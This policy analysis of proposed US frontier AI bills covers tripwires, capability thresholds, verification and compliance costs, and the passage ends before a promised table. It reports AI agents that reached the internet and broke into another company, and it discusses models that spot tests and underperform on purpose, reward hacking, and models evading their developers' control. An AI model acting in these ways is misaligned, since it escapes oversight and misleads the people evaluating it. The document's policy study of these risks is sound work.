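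The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization with a federal license. It would judge both whether the framework was good and whether the company followed it. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* compares the similar scheme in the June draft of the Great American AI Act to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, under which managers design financial controls and auditors test them. The commentary says one benefit of the scheme is that it does not freeze the safety practices of 2026 into statute.

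The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do about any weaknesses, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was enough. By day 30 the under secretary for AI security would have a summary of the findings, the verifier's opinion and a copy of the framework. If new information undermined an earlier clean report, the verifier would have to file a supplement within seven days.

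The bill is less clear about whether the company would have to take the advice. It penalizes a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, withholds access or misleads the government in its response, but not one that openly declines a recommendation. The under secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might include declining a recommendation. The revised outline provides for corrective orders when a developer leaves serious risks unaddressed, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Under the July text, the sure route to a binding order is for the verifier to find an imminent catastrophic risk and refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then use the emergency power.

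The standard is also looser than a tripwire. A verifier would assess whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a model likely to speed up medical research should be allowed to run despite a real chance of escape. An if-then commitment would require the company to close the network first, however useful the model was.

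Verification would start slowly. The under secretary would have to write licensing rules and then license the first verifier, and the duty to hire one begins up to a year after that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do the checking at first and hand it over gradually, if at all. That would suit loss of control because CAISI already has some of the necessary expertise, though it would need far more staff.

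### When an agency sets the minimum

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum requirements for frameworks to the under secretary, who must review them at least once a year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which implies that the developer picks them. If the under secretary prescribed a specific tripwire, a company could argue in court that Congress had not authorized it. That argument has been more likely to succeed since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

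The under secretary could still require every framework to use the if-then form, which would be useful and fairly safe. Each company would have to name at least one tripwire for loss of control, list the safeguards it triggers, and say what the company will stop doing if those safeguards are not ready. The company would choose the contents. Reviewers could then see at once if a company had left out the commitment to stop or made it meaningless, and a prosecutor would have a definite promise to enforce.

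The SAFE AI Act goes much further, with safety standards set by the government. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. According to her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said the bill is designed so that safety "never depends on a company's promise". Most of the measures, though, would not take effect for 18 months.

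### When Congress fixes both parts

None of the main bills of 2026 writes a specific capability tripwire and its consequence into statute. The closest attempt is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Sens. Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT), which would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Any developer whose system crossed a compute threshold would have to take part before putting the system on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

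The trigger in that bill is the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count but a poor indicator of whether a model can escape, and the consequence is a test. A full if-then statute would turn the commitment above into law, with a capability as the trigger and a closed network as the consequence. A developer that ran a model with that capability on an open network would break the law even if its own framework allowed it or was rewritten to allow it. The company would still choose how to build the sandbox and the monitoring software. Unless the statute said otherwise, it would also run the test that decides whether the rule applies. To change that, Congress would have to give the job to an agency or an approved outsider, or at least let one repeat the test.

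### Too early or too late

In 2024 even supporters of if-then commitments doubted that Congress should require companies to follow specific ones. Karnofsky thought it was probably too early. An essay in Transformer, written around the time of the fight over California's S.B. 1047, agreed, arguing that nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or how to make them safe. It argued that the law should instead hold companies to commitments they wrote themselves. Some of that uncertainty remains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that key requirements in the federal plan OpenAI proposed in June rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

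If a statute sets a tripwire too low, ordinary models trigger it and companies spend money on pointless precautions. If it sets the tripwire too high, companies can cite the law as proof that a dangerous model is safe. Congress would have to pass another law to correct either mistake, while an agency could amend a regulation in a year or so.

But waiting is also risky. The same essay in Transformer warned that lawmakers might be too late if they started only when a model crossed a tripwire and legislation took another 24 months. The past two years support that warning. In late August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the bill would no longer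 advance, according to Faisal. The July agents went from first reaching the internet to breaking into another company in about seven weeks, which is faster than any ordinary bill moves.

Karnofsky estimated in September 2024 that the practices might be ready for formal standards, and then for regulation, in about two years. That date has passed with mixed results. It is still hard to say exactly when a model becomes able to escape. It is much less controversial that a capable hacking agent should be monitored and have no hidden route to the internet. The case against writing fixed rules now is therefore stronger for tripwires than for safeguards.

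Congress could pass a statute under which a model that reaches the loss-of-control tripwire may not run with tools unless its developer has isolated it, is monitoring it and can shut it down. An agency would set the tripwire and revise it every year. To stop the agency from missing its deadline, the statute could include a cautious default tripwire that applies until the agency replaces it.

Congress set such a default in 1984, when it decided that companies should not bury untreated hazardous waste but left the treatment standards to the Environmental Protection Agency. It gave the agency a series of deadlines, the last in May 1990, and banned from landfill any waste that still had no standard by then. The agency often missed deadlines, but it finished the last set of standards on time. Industry wanted the standards too, because the alternative was a ban. AI developers would have the same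 reason to help an agency finish defining its tripwire if the default were stricter than they liked.

### What the Constitution allows

Laws that take effect when a specified event occurs have a long history, and courts have usually upheld them. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that exempted sugar, coffee and some other goods from duties. The President had to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he found unreasonable, and Congress had already set the rates that would then apply. The Court reasoned that the President was only finding the fact on which Congress had made the law depend, not making law himself. A statute that fixed both the AI tripwire and its consequence would have at least as strong a defense.

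If an agency sets the tripwire, the relevant case is *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). The Court upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. That remains the test, and it is easy to pass. Only in 1935 has the Court struck down statutes for giving the executive too much lawmaking power, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the federal fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. An instruction to set the tripwire where a model could probably escape its developer's control would be more specific than many delegations that courts have upheld.

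*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits who can decide that a model has reached the tripwire. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded a target, and had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, determine the cuts. The Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove, as it can the Comptroller General, cannot execute the law. An AI statute should therefore assign the finding to an executive official such as the Secretary of Commerce, not to the audit office or a congressional commission. The FRONTIER Act complies with this rule because it asks the audit office only for annual reports on the market for verifiers.

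Using a private verifier's finding as an automatic trigger is riskier. Courts are wary of letting private parties regulate other businesses, and a company facing a shutdown would sue. It is safer to have the verifier make a recommendation and a federal official confirm it.

### Would Congress let the trigger operate?

After *Bowsher*, Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and carried on passing laws with automatic cuts. Their record is discouraging.

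The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (Statutory PAYGO) requires the budget office to tally how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the tally shows a net cost at the end of a congressional session, the President must cut a range of benefit programs, including up to 4% of Medicare payments. In its first 15 years, the law never produced a cut. In December 2017, President Trump signed a tax law that would have required about $136 billion in cuts the next year. The same day, he signed a spending law that kept the tax law's cost off the tally. Congress postponed the cuts triggered by its 2021 pandemic relief law more than once. In November 2025, after another large tax cut, Congress reset the tally to zero in the law that ended that fall's government shutdown.

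Automatic spending cuts take effect when Congress can't agree on how to stop them. A 2011 law scheduled cuts that both parties disliked, in the hope of forcing them to agree on the deficit. They didn't, and about $85 billion in cuts began in March 2013. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, Congress passed a fix for the controllers within a week but left most of the other cuts in place.

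An AI tripwire would be harder to waive than PAYGO's cuts, and in that respect more like the 2013 cuts. Lawmakers who trigger PAYGO's cuts are already passing a law and can add a waiver to it. A developer whose model crossed a tripwire would need Congress and the President to agree on a separate law, and agreement on AI has been scarce. The developer could also ask for a paragraph in the next spending bill, as Medicare providers do. Its case would be strongest when the model was most useful, with customers waiting for it and a rival about to release something similar. If the restriction disrupted a service that voters already relied on, Congress might act as fast as it did for the airports.

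Narrow consequences would make a waiver less tempting. Few people outside a company would have reason to object if a rule made it close a network connection before resuming testing, but many would if the rule halted the model's release for a year.

The President can also block a trigger without Congress by declining to enforce it. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business by January 19, 2025, or lose access to American app stores. The deadline passed without a sale. The next day, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the reprieve until a deal closed a year later. An AI statute that only the Attorney General can enforce would have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this for its framework duty by letting state attorneys general who opt in ask a court to order a developer to comply.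 Congress could give them the same right to enforce a tripwire.

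## Can capability thresholds reliably trigger legal powers?

A capability threshold in a statute works only if someone can tell whether a given model has reached it, and capability tests seldom give a clear yes or no. That is one reason Congress has mostly relied on other triggers, which are easier to check but less related to whether a model might escape.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law can tie a duty or power to the amount of computation used to train a model, the company's size or spending, a measured capability, or an official's finding that a model is dangerous.

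| Trigger | How easily can someone check it? | How closely does it track loss-of-control risk? | How fast does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easily, from chip and billing records | Loosely | Quickly, as training methods improve |
| Company size or spending | Very easily, from audited accounts | Hardly at all | Slowly |
| Measured capability | With difficulty | Closely, if the test is a good one | The definition slowly, the test within months |
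| An official's finding | Only by reviewing the reasons | As closely as the official's information allows | Not at all |

Before a model exists, its developer can calculate the training compute from the number of chips and how long they will run, so the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act can cover a developer as soon as it has "initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

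Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in their skill at hacking or deception. Training compute also leaves out what a developer adds when it runs the model, such as tools, extra time to reason, or a message board where agents can coordinate, as they did in July.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computation. An early example came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones but was trained with roughly a thirtieth of 10^26 operations.

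A financial threshold is easier to check, and it spares small firms. A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office praised the FRONTIER Act for recognizing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But revenue measures commercial success, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could train the most dangerous model in the world and fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory in part, because its basic transparency duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of size, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. The laboratory would still escape the Act's duties to write a safety framework and pay for audits, which also depend on revenue.

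An official can weigh any evidence available at the time, so a finding never becomes obsolete the way a numerical threshold does. But the official can still make the finding too late, if nobody tells them what happened, or make it for the wrong reasons.

### What the bills of 2026 rely on

The two House bills that would let the government restrict a model both use compute and money to decide which companies the law covers. An official's finding, rather than a test score, then activates the power. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Kill Switch Act requires a finding of an incident.

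Test results could still serve as evidence. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for judging such a risk, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment using those methods before the Secretary makes the finding that supports a final order. But the Secretary has no duty to publish methods, and can issue a provisional order without the assessment. Congress could tell CAISI to publish a test for loss of control, which would let the Secretary base the finding on measurements while still leaving the decision to a person.

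Two lighter bills do use capability to decide what they cover. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let Commerce designate models by capability. Sen. Mark Warner's (D-VA) *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* goes further, defining a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop the evaluations that determine what counts as a high level. A company would have to give the NSA access to such a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it.

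So some legislation proposed in 2026 does use capability thresholds. But neither of these texts names a test or a score, and in both cases a model that crosses the threshold faces scrutiny rather than a restriction. Under Warner's bill, companies would also have to guess at first whether a model is covered, because the duty to give the NSA access would apply even before the board finished its evaluations. A company that guessed wrong could be fined at least $100,000 a day, although it would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. The duty applies to models about to enter the market, so it would probably not have covered the internal model that drove most of the July intrusion.

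The preference for compute and money is partly habit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the frontier-model provisions in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act closely track the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's law also uses 10^26 operations, a figure already familiar from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Legal certainty probably explains more. A company needs to know in advance whether a standing duty applies to it, and it can't know what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested the model. For an emergency power, evidence of danger matters more than advance notice. So it makes sense for a bill to use a crude number to decide who is covered and an official's finding to trigger action. The weakness is that after a company is covered, nothing leads to that finding unless someone reports a problem,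 however capable the company's model becomes.

### The thresholds developers have set for themselves

The most detailed capability thresholds are in the companies' own frameworks, and an agency that had to write a tripwire would probably start from them. Three bear directly on loss of control:

- OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has a High threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize this from a superhuman research agent, or from a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
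- Anthropic assessed its Claude Opus 5 model against a threshold of "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". An earlier version of its policy described a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year.
- Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, has a threshold for models that are stealthy enough, and understand their own situation well enough, that the company could not rule out their significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards.

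Google DeepMind's threshold is the most directly relevant to loss of control. The research thresholds are indirectly relevant because a company that automated its research might produce new models faster than its staff could check them.

Thresholds based on research acceleration would also make awkward legal triggers. An official could not measure acceleration by testing a model in isolation. They would need the company's internal records, and would have to separate the model's contribution from that of new chips, new staff or new ideas. OpenAI's second indicator of full automation would require months of accelerated progress before anyone could confirm it, by which time the company might have trained several more models. A law could use a narrower test, such as whether a model can complete a set research project without help. That would be easier to check, but weaker evidence that research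 as a whole had sped up.

### What the latest models have reached

The clearest case so far of a model crossing a capability threshold is in hacking. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model in September, OpenAI (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company planned to limit the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

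Before the release, OpenAI had announced more cautiously that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. If a tripwire required the government to prove that a model had reached the Critical level, a company could spend months disputing the evidence in court. If the tripwire applied whenever the developer couldn't rule out that level, the company would have to act at once, though some of the models it restricted would turn out to be harmless.

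The hacking threshold is also a poor substitute for a loss-of-control threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July intrusion, at High, a level below Critical. A legal power triggered at Critical would not have applied to it.

Research is becoming automated gradually, and no obvious line separates models that help researchers from models that replace them. Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. That is a step toward automation, but people could still be choosing the experiments and judging the results.

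Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, can help with known chemical and biological weapons but do not cross its threshold for novel ones. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A statute that depended on such a judgment could treat two nearly identical models in opposite ways.

In its system card for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than a capability test score. This supports using incidents as a trigger alongside capability, since an incident can reveal how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

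Outside evaluators have had some part in these assessments. METR tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. But in each case the company decided whether its own threshold had been met.

Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the model as the first evaluated under the company's February 2026 policy, which puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may be a more honest way to describe a model, but if Congress wrote "overall risk" into a statute, the trigger would in practice be an official's finding.

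### What the tests can miss

A test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it. Someone with better tools may be able to make the same model do much more. Warner's phrase about what someone "could" modify a model to do accounts for this, but it also requires testers to predict what other people could devise. Developers also have to look for abilities they did not intend to create. For example, Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking and attributes its hacking skill mainly to general improvement.

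Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly every task, because they can't distinguish a model just over a threshold from one far beyond it. Developers respond by changing their tests. Two of the five hacking tests in the Opus 5 card were new to Anthropic's reports. On September 22, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added results from updated versions of some of its alignment tests to the system card. A regulation that named a particular version of a test could be out of date before it took effect. A better law would describe the capability in words and let an agency choose the tests.

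Cheating, known technically as reward hacking, makes test scores harder to interpret. A model that finds the answer key can appear more capable at the task than it is, and the cheating itself may be a warning about how the model will behave. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a note on reward hacking in its section on autonomy tests. Any official who relied on a score would also need the test logs.

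Another problem is that developers evaluate their own models. A company chooses the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, sets the passing score and interprets the result, all while it stands to profit from releasing the model. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is some evidence that companies do not always hide an awkward result, but no legal penalty or restriction depended on that result. A company might be less forthcoming if one did.

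Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better or perform worse than they would in ordinary use. If a model performed worse on purpose, its low score would look like proof of safety. Testers can check for this, but no method is conclusive. The problem is worst for loss of control, because the skills that would let a model evade its developer would also help it mislead a tester.

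### How a good test can produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate test can mislead when dangerous models are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers examine 1,000 model versions over several years, including training snapshots, and that 20 of them could escape their developers' control. The test flags 90% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

The test would then catch 18 of the 20 dangerous versions, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 67 versions flagged, 49 (73%) would be safe, even though the test would classify about 95% of all versions correctly.

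The general formula uses three quantities: *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *f* is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are false is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The following table shows how the result changes with different invented assumptions.

| Invented case | Dangerous versions per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
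|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| Original test, danger more common | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 18% |
| Stricter test that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% | 20 | 12 | 8 | About 10 | About 45% |
| Two independent tests, each like the original; a model must fail both | 20 | About 16 | About 4 | 2 or 3 | About 13% |

If dangerous models became more common, officials could trust the same test's alarms more, but the test would also miss ten times as many dangerous versions. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss eight of the original 20 dangerous versions. Adding a second test looks like the best improvement, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two tests that use the same weak prompts would tend to miss the same models.

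A 73% false-alarm rate would be tolerable if an alarm only required a developer to close a network connection and let CAISI run a second test, but indefensible if each alarm halted a release for months. A law could therefore use a sensitive first test to trigger minor precautions and require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures.

Nobody knows the error rates. Doctors measure how often a test misses a disease by comparing its results with confirmed cases, but there are too few confirmed cases of models that can escape to do the same here. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, but an artificial case may be easier to catch than a real one. An agency that publishes a threshold should also publish its best estimate of both kinds of error, with the uncertainty, so that a court reviewing an order does not treat a score as proof of what a model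 can do.

### Who should declare that a model has crossed?

The developer will nearly always be the first to know when a model tests near the threshold, so the law should require it to report any such result. The developer should not make the final decision about whether the threshold has been met. CAISI could repeat the test with its own staff and tools if it had more money and a legal right of access. An executive official, such as the under secretary for AI security, could then make the declaration. A fixed deadline of perhaps two weeks would keep the process from stalling, and the least burdensome precautions would apply in the meantime.

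The members of Warner's board would come from NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and Treasury, along with outside experts, some of them from AI companies. They would decide by majority vote and could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly benefit. The board would be well suited to deciding what a test should measure, because it would include people who know the models, but meetings and recusals would make it a poor choice for declaring that a particular model had crossed a threshold. Warner's bill does not clearly give the board the job of making that declaration. The bill would let a company contest whether its model belongs on a public registry, under rules that NIST would write.

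The burden of proof should depend on what the threshold triggers. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for requiring precautions, because the developer has the best access to the model and should bear the consequences of its own uncertainty. To order a model stopped, the government should have to show why the danger is real, as the FRONTIER Act requires.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise, but not lower, its thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. (The July text prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", but the drafters clearly meant 10^26.) At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

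Raising a threshold will sometimes make sense. As computation gets cheaper, more developers of harmless models will use more than 10^26 operations, and a small company might reasonably want a guarantee that no future official will extend the law to cover it.

But the bill also requires the under secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer build the same model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The under secretary could reach and publish that conclusion, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

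A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. An emergency order can cover such a model, but the small model would qualify as a frontier model only if its own training exceeded 10^26 operations.

A developer below the federal threshold could escape both the federal duties and any new state duties on reporting, transparency or auditing. The bill bans new state duties on these subjects, and the ban protects almost anyone who builds or owns a model, regardless of compute or revenue.

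The other bills are more flexible. CISA could broaden or narrow the Kill Switch Act's definitions in its yearly updates, and the U.S. House draft directs the agency to consider what the technology can do. That flexibility will matter because the Act measures computation by its price. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computation before the law applied, even though nobody had decided to relax it. The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act gives Commerce a general power to write regulations but no schedule for revising the thresholds. Warner's board would have to reassess its evaluations periodically, but at no set interval.

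For the FRONTIER Act, the simplest fix would be to let the under secretary lower a threshold after giving Congress 60 days' notice. A more precise fix would keep the thresholds but also count a model as a frontier model if it matched an already covered model on CAISI's tests for hacking and evasion of control, however little computation it took to train. False alarms would matter less here than for an emergency order, because a small developer covered by mistake could still release its models. It would have to publish a short report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.

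## What would each option cost AI developers?

An AI law can cost a developer money through paperwork and the staff to do it, engineering work, delays, and uncertainty about what officials might order later. Official estimates deal almost entirely with paperwork, which is probably the smallest of the four. The other figures below combine published numbers with invented assumptions, so they show only the rough size of each cost.

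### Paperwork and staff

The closest official estimate of the work a monitoring office would require of developers comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. In the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on this, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Commerce never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

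*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that if 15 companies shared the work, each would spend 333 hours a year on it. Will Rinehart, a free-market analyst, notes that three trade groups told Commerce the total was far too low. He also asked three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. This is a weak check, because the chatbots have no experience of complying with the rule.

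Even the high figures are small for a frontier developer. At $395 an hour, a market rate Rinehart quotes for contract software engineers, 333 hours would cost about $132,000 and 1,140 hours about $450,000. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) applies the same method to an early text of New York's RAISE Act that also required audits and safety testing, and reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At the same rate, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

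The AI Incident Reporting Act would not require quarterly reports, so it could cost less than the Commerce rule in a year with few incidents. But if Commerce left the entry on deceptive behavior as broad as it is in the bill, a developer might file 1,000 reports a year about petty cheating. At ten hours each, those reports would cost about $4 million.

CISA's 2024 proposal for the cyber-reporting law known as CIRCIA is a second official benchmark. The agency estimated that industry would pay about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or an average of about $400 a year for each of some 316,000 organizations. The average is low partly because most of them would never have an incident to report. The actual cost is still unknown because the final rule was awaiting White House review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

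There appears to be no official estimate of what developers would pay under California's S.B. 53 or the main federal bills of 2026. The Congressional Budget Office usually prepares an estimate only after a full committee approves a bill. The California Legislature's analysis of S.B. 53 covers only the state's own costs, about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It is based on a July 2025 version of the bill that still included audits.

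Official estimates can also be far too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial controls to cost the average company $91,000 a year. Two years later, a survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, a professional association, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The commission had left out outside auditors' fees, and the survey covered mostly large companies, but these differences do not explain the nearly fiftyfold gap. The audits in the FRONTIER Act resemble those under Sarbanes-Oxley, so a large developer should probably budget millions of dollars for them.

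### Testing and engineering

If-then commitments require a developer to test its models and build safeguards. The best available estimate for the testing comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which costed the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation in Europe. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it arrived at about €1.4 million:

- €644,000 for a five-person team to run extra internal tests for a little over five months;
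- €410,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for technical documents and a quality-management system.

The €1.4 million was 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion The Future Society thought a developer would have to invest to build such a model. That percentage is too low, because the €2 billion includes the full price of chips that the developer could reuse for other models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of individual training programs for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. €1.4 million is about half a percent of a $300 million program. The Future Society, which favored binding rules, also assumed that developers already did most of the necessary safety work.

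Critics of AI rules often quote a much higher share. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. The estimate comes from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, who looked at companies that had none of the required practices and systems that cost about €170,000 to build, so 17% is about €29,000. That percentage may be fair for a small company making hiring software, but it isn't a useful guide for a model that costs a thousand times more.

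No one seems to have published a cost estimate for the safeguards against loss of control. Suppose a developer needed 20 engineers to isolate its test machines and maintain shutdown controls. At about €425,000 each, the highest safety salary The Future Society found in 2023, they would cost about €8.5 million a year before overhead.

Monitoring could cost much more, because its cost grows with the amount of work the agents do. If software that checked agents' reasoning used 1% as much computation as the agents, a company that spent $5 billion a year running them would pay another $50 million. A careful developer would monitor its agents anyway, so the law would not be responsible for much of this spending. Companies that have skipped monitoring would pay the full amount because of the law, but they are also where the law is most needed.

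### Delay

A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion to build, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. If the owner wrote that off evenly over five years, each idle day would waste about $22 million. An order under the FRONTIER Act that idled the whole site for 45 days would waste about $1 billion, far more than the cost of all the paperwork in this section. The company would use the machines for something else, unless the order covered its main models or no other large job was ready.

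A monitoring office would not delay AI developers, and a standby power would delay them only after a trigger. An if-then commitment delays a developer that reaches a tripwire before its safeguards are ready, so the developer has some control over the delay. OpenAI's pause after the July incident suggests that finishing safeguards late can burden a developer much more than building them on time.

Pre-release approval, which Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require, delays every covered release. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day more than the one it replaces, and approval takes 90 days, the length of government access in an early draft of the June executive order. The developer would earn $900 million less during the delay. It might recover some of that later, but not if customers had already switched to a competitor's model. The delay would cost much less if officials could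 review the model while the developer was still running its own tests.

Medical devices give some idea of how approval works for new technology. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that American regulators took about 34% longer, or 7.2 months, to approve the first high-risk device of a new kind than to approve the devices that followed it. Stern estimated that a delay of that length cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the gap, but approval became much faster once regulators had published objective guidelines. Nearly every frontier AI system submitted for approval would be the first of its kind, and few such guidelines exist for frontier AI.

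The table puts the rough estimates side by side.

| Option | Paperwork and staff | Engineering | Delay | Uncertainty about orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring office | About $0.1–1 million a year; several million if the definitions are vague | Almost none | None | Low |
| Standby power | Little until officials use it | About €8.5 million a year if the law also requires shutdown controls | None until an order, then up to $22 million a day per idle gigawatt | High if orders have no time limit |
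| If-then commitments | About €1.4 million per model | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for monitoring | Only while safeguards are missing | Moderate until an agency sets the tripwire |
| Pre-release approval | At least as much as for if-then commitments | Similar to if-then commitments | Every release; about $900 million for 90 days in the example above | High until an agency publishes its criteria |

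### Why an unused power can deter investment

A standby power adds almost no direct costs for a company that never receives an order, but the company still has to consider possible future orders when deciding whether to build a data center. It can't get its money back if an official later stops it from using the data center.

Economists treat this as a question about the value of waiting. In a 1983 paper, Ben Bernanke showed that when an investment is irreversible, the decision to wait depends on how bad the possible losses are, not on how large the possible gains are. A company that waits can still benefit from good news later, and it avoids being stuck with a failing project if the news is bad. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

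Suppose a project costs *I* and is worth *G* if no order comes or *B* if one does. The probability of an order is *q*. A company that waits a year learns which outcome it faces and invests only if the project is still worth more than it costs, but the year's delay reduces the value of the profit at an interest rate *r*. If an order would turn the project into a loss (*B* is less than *I*), waiting is the better choice when

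*q*(*I* − *B*) > (1 − *q*)(*G* − *I*) × *r*/(1 + *r*).

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is what the company gives up by earning its profit a year late. If the project would make a profit even after an order, the company would invest with or without one, so waiting only delays the profit. In the following table, which uses invented numbers, the project costs $1 billion and is worth $1.3 billion without an order, and the interest rate is 10%.

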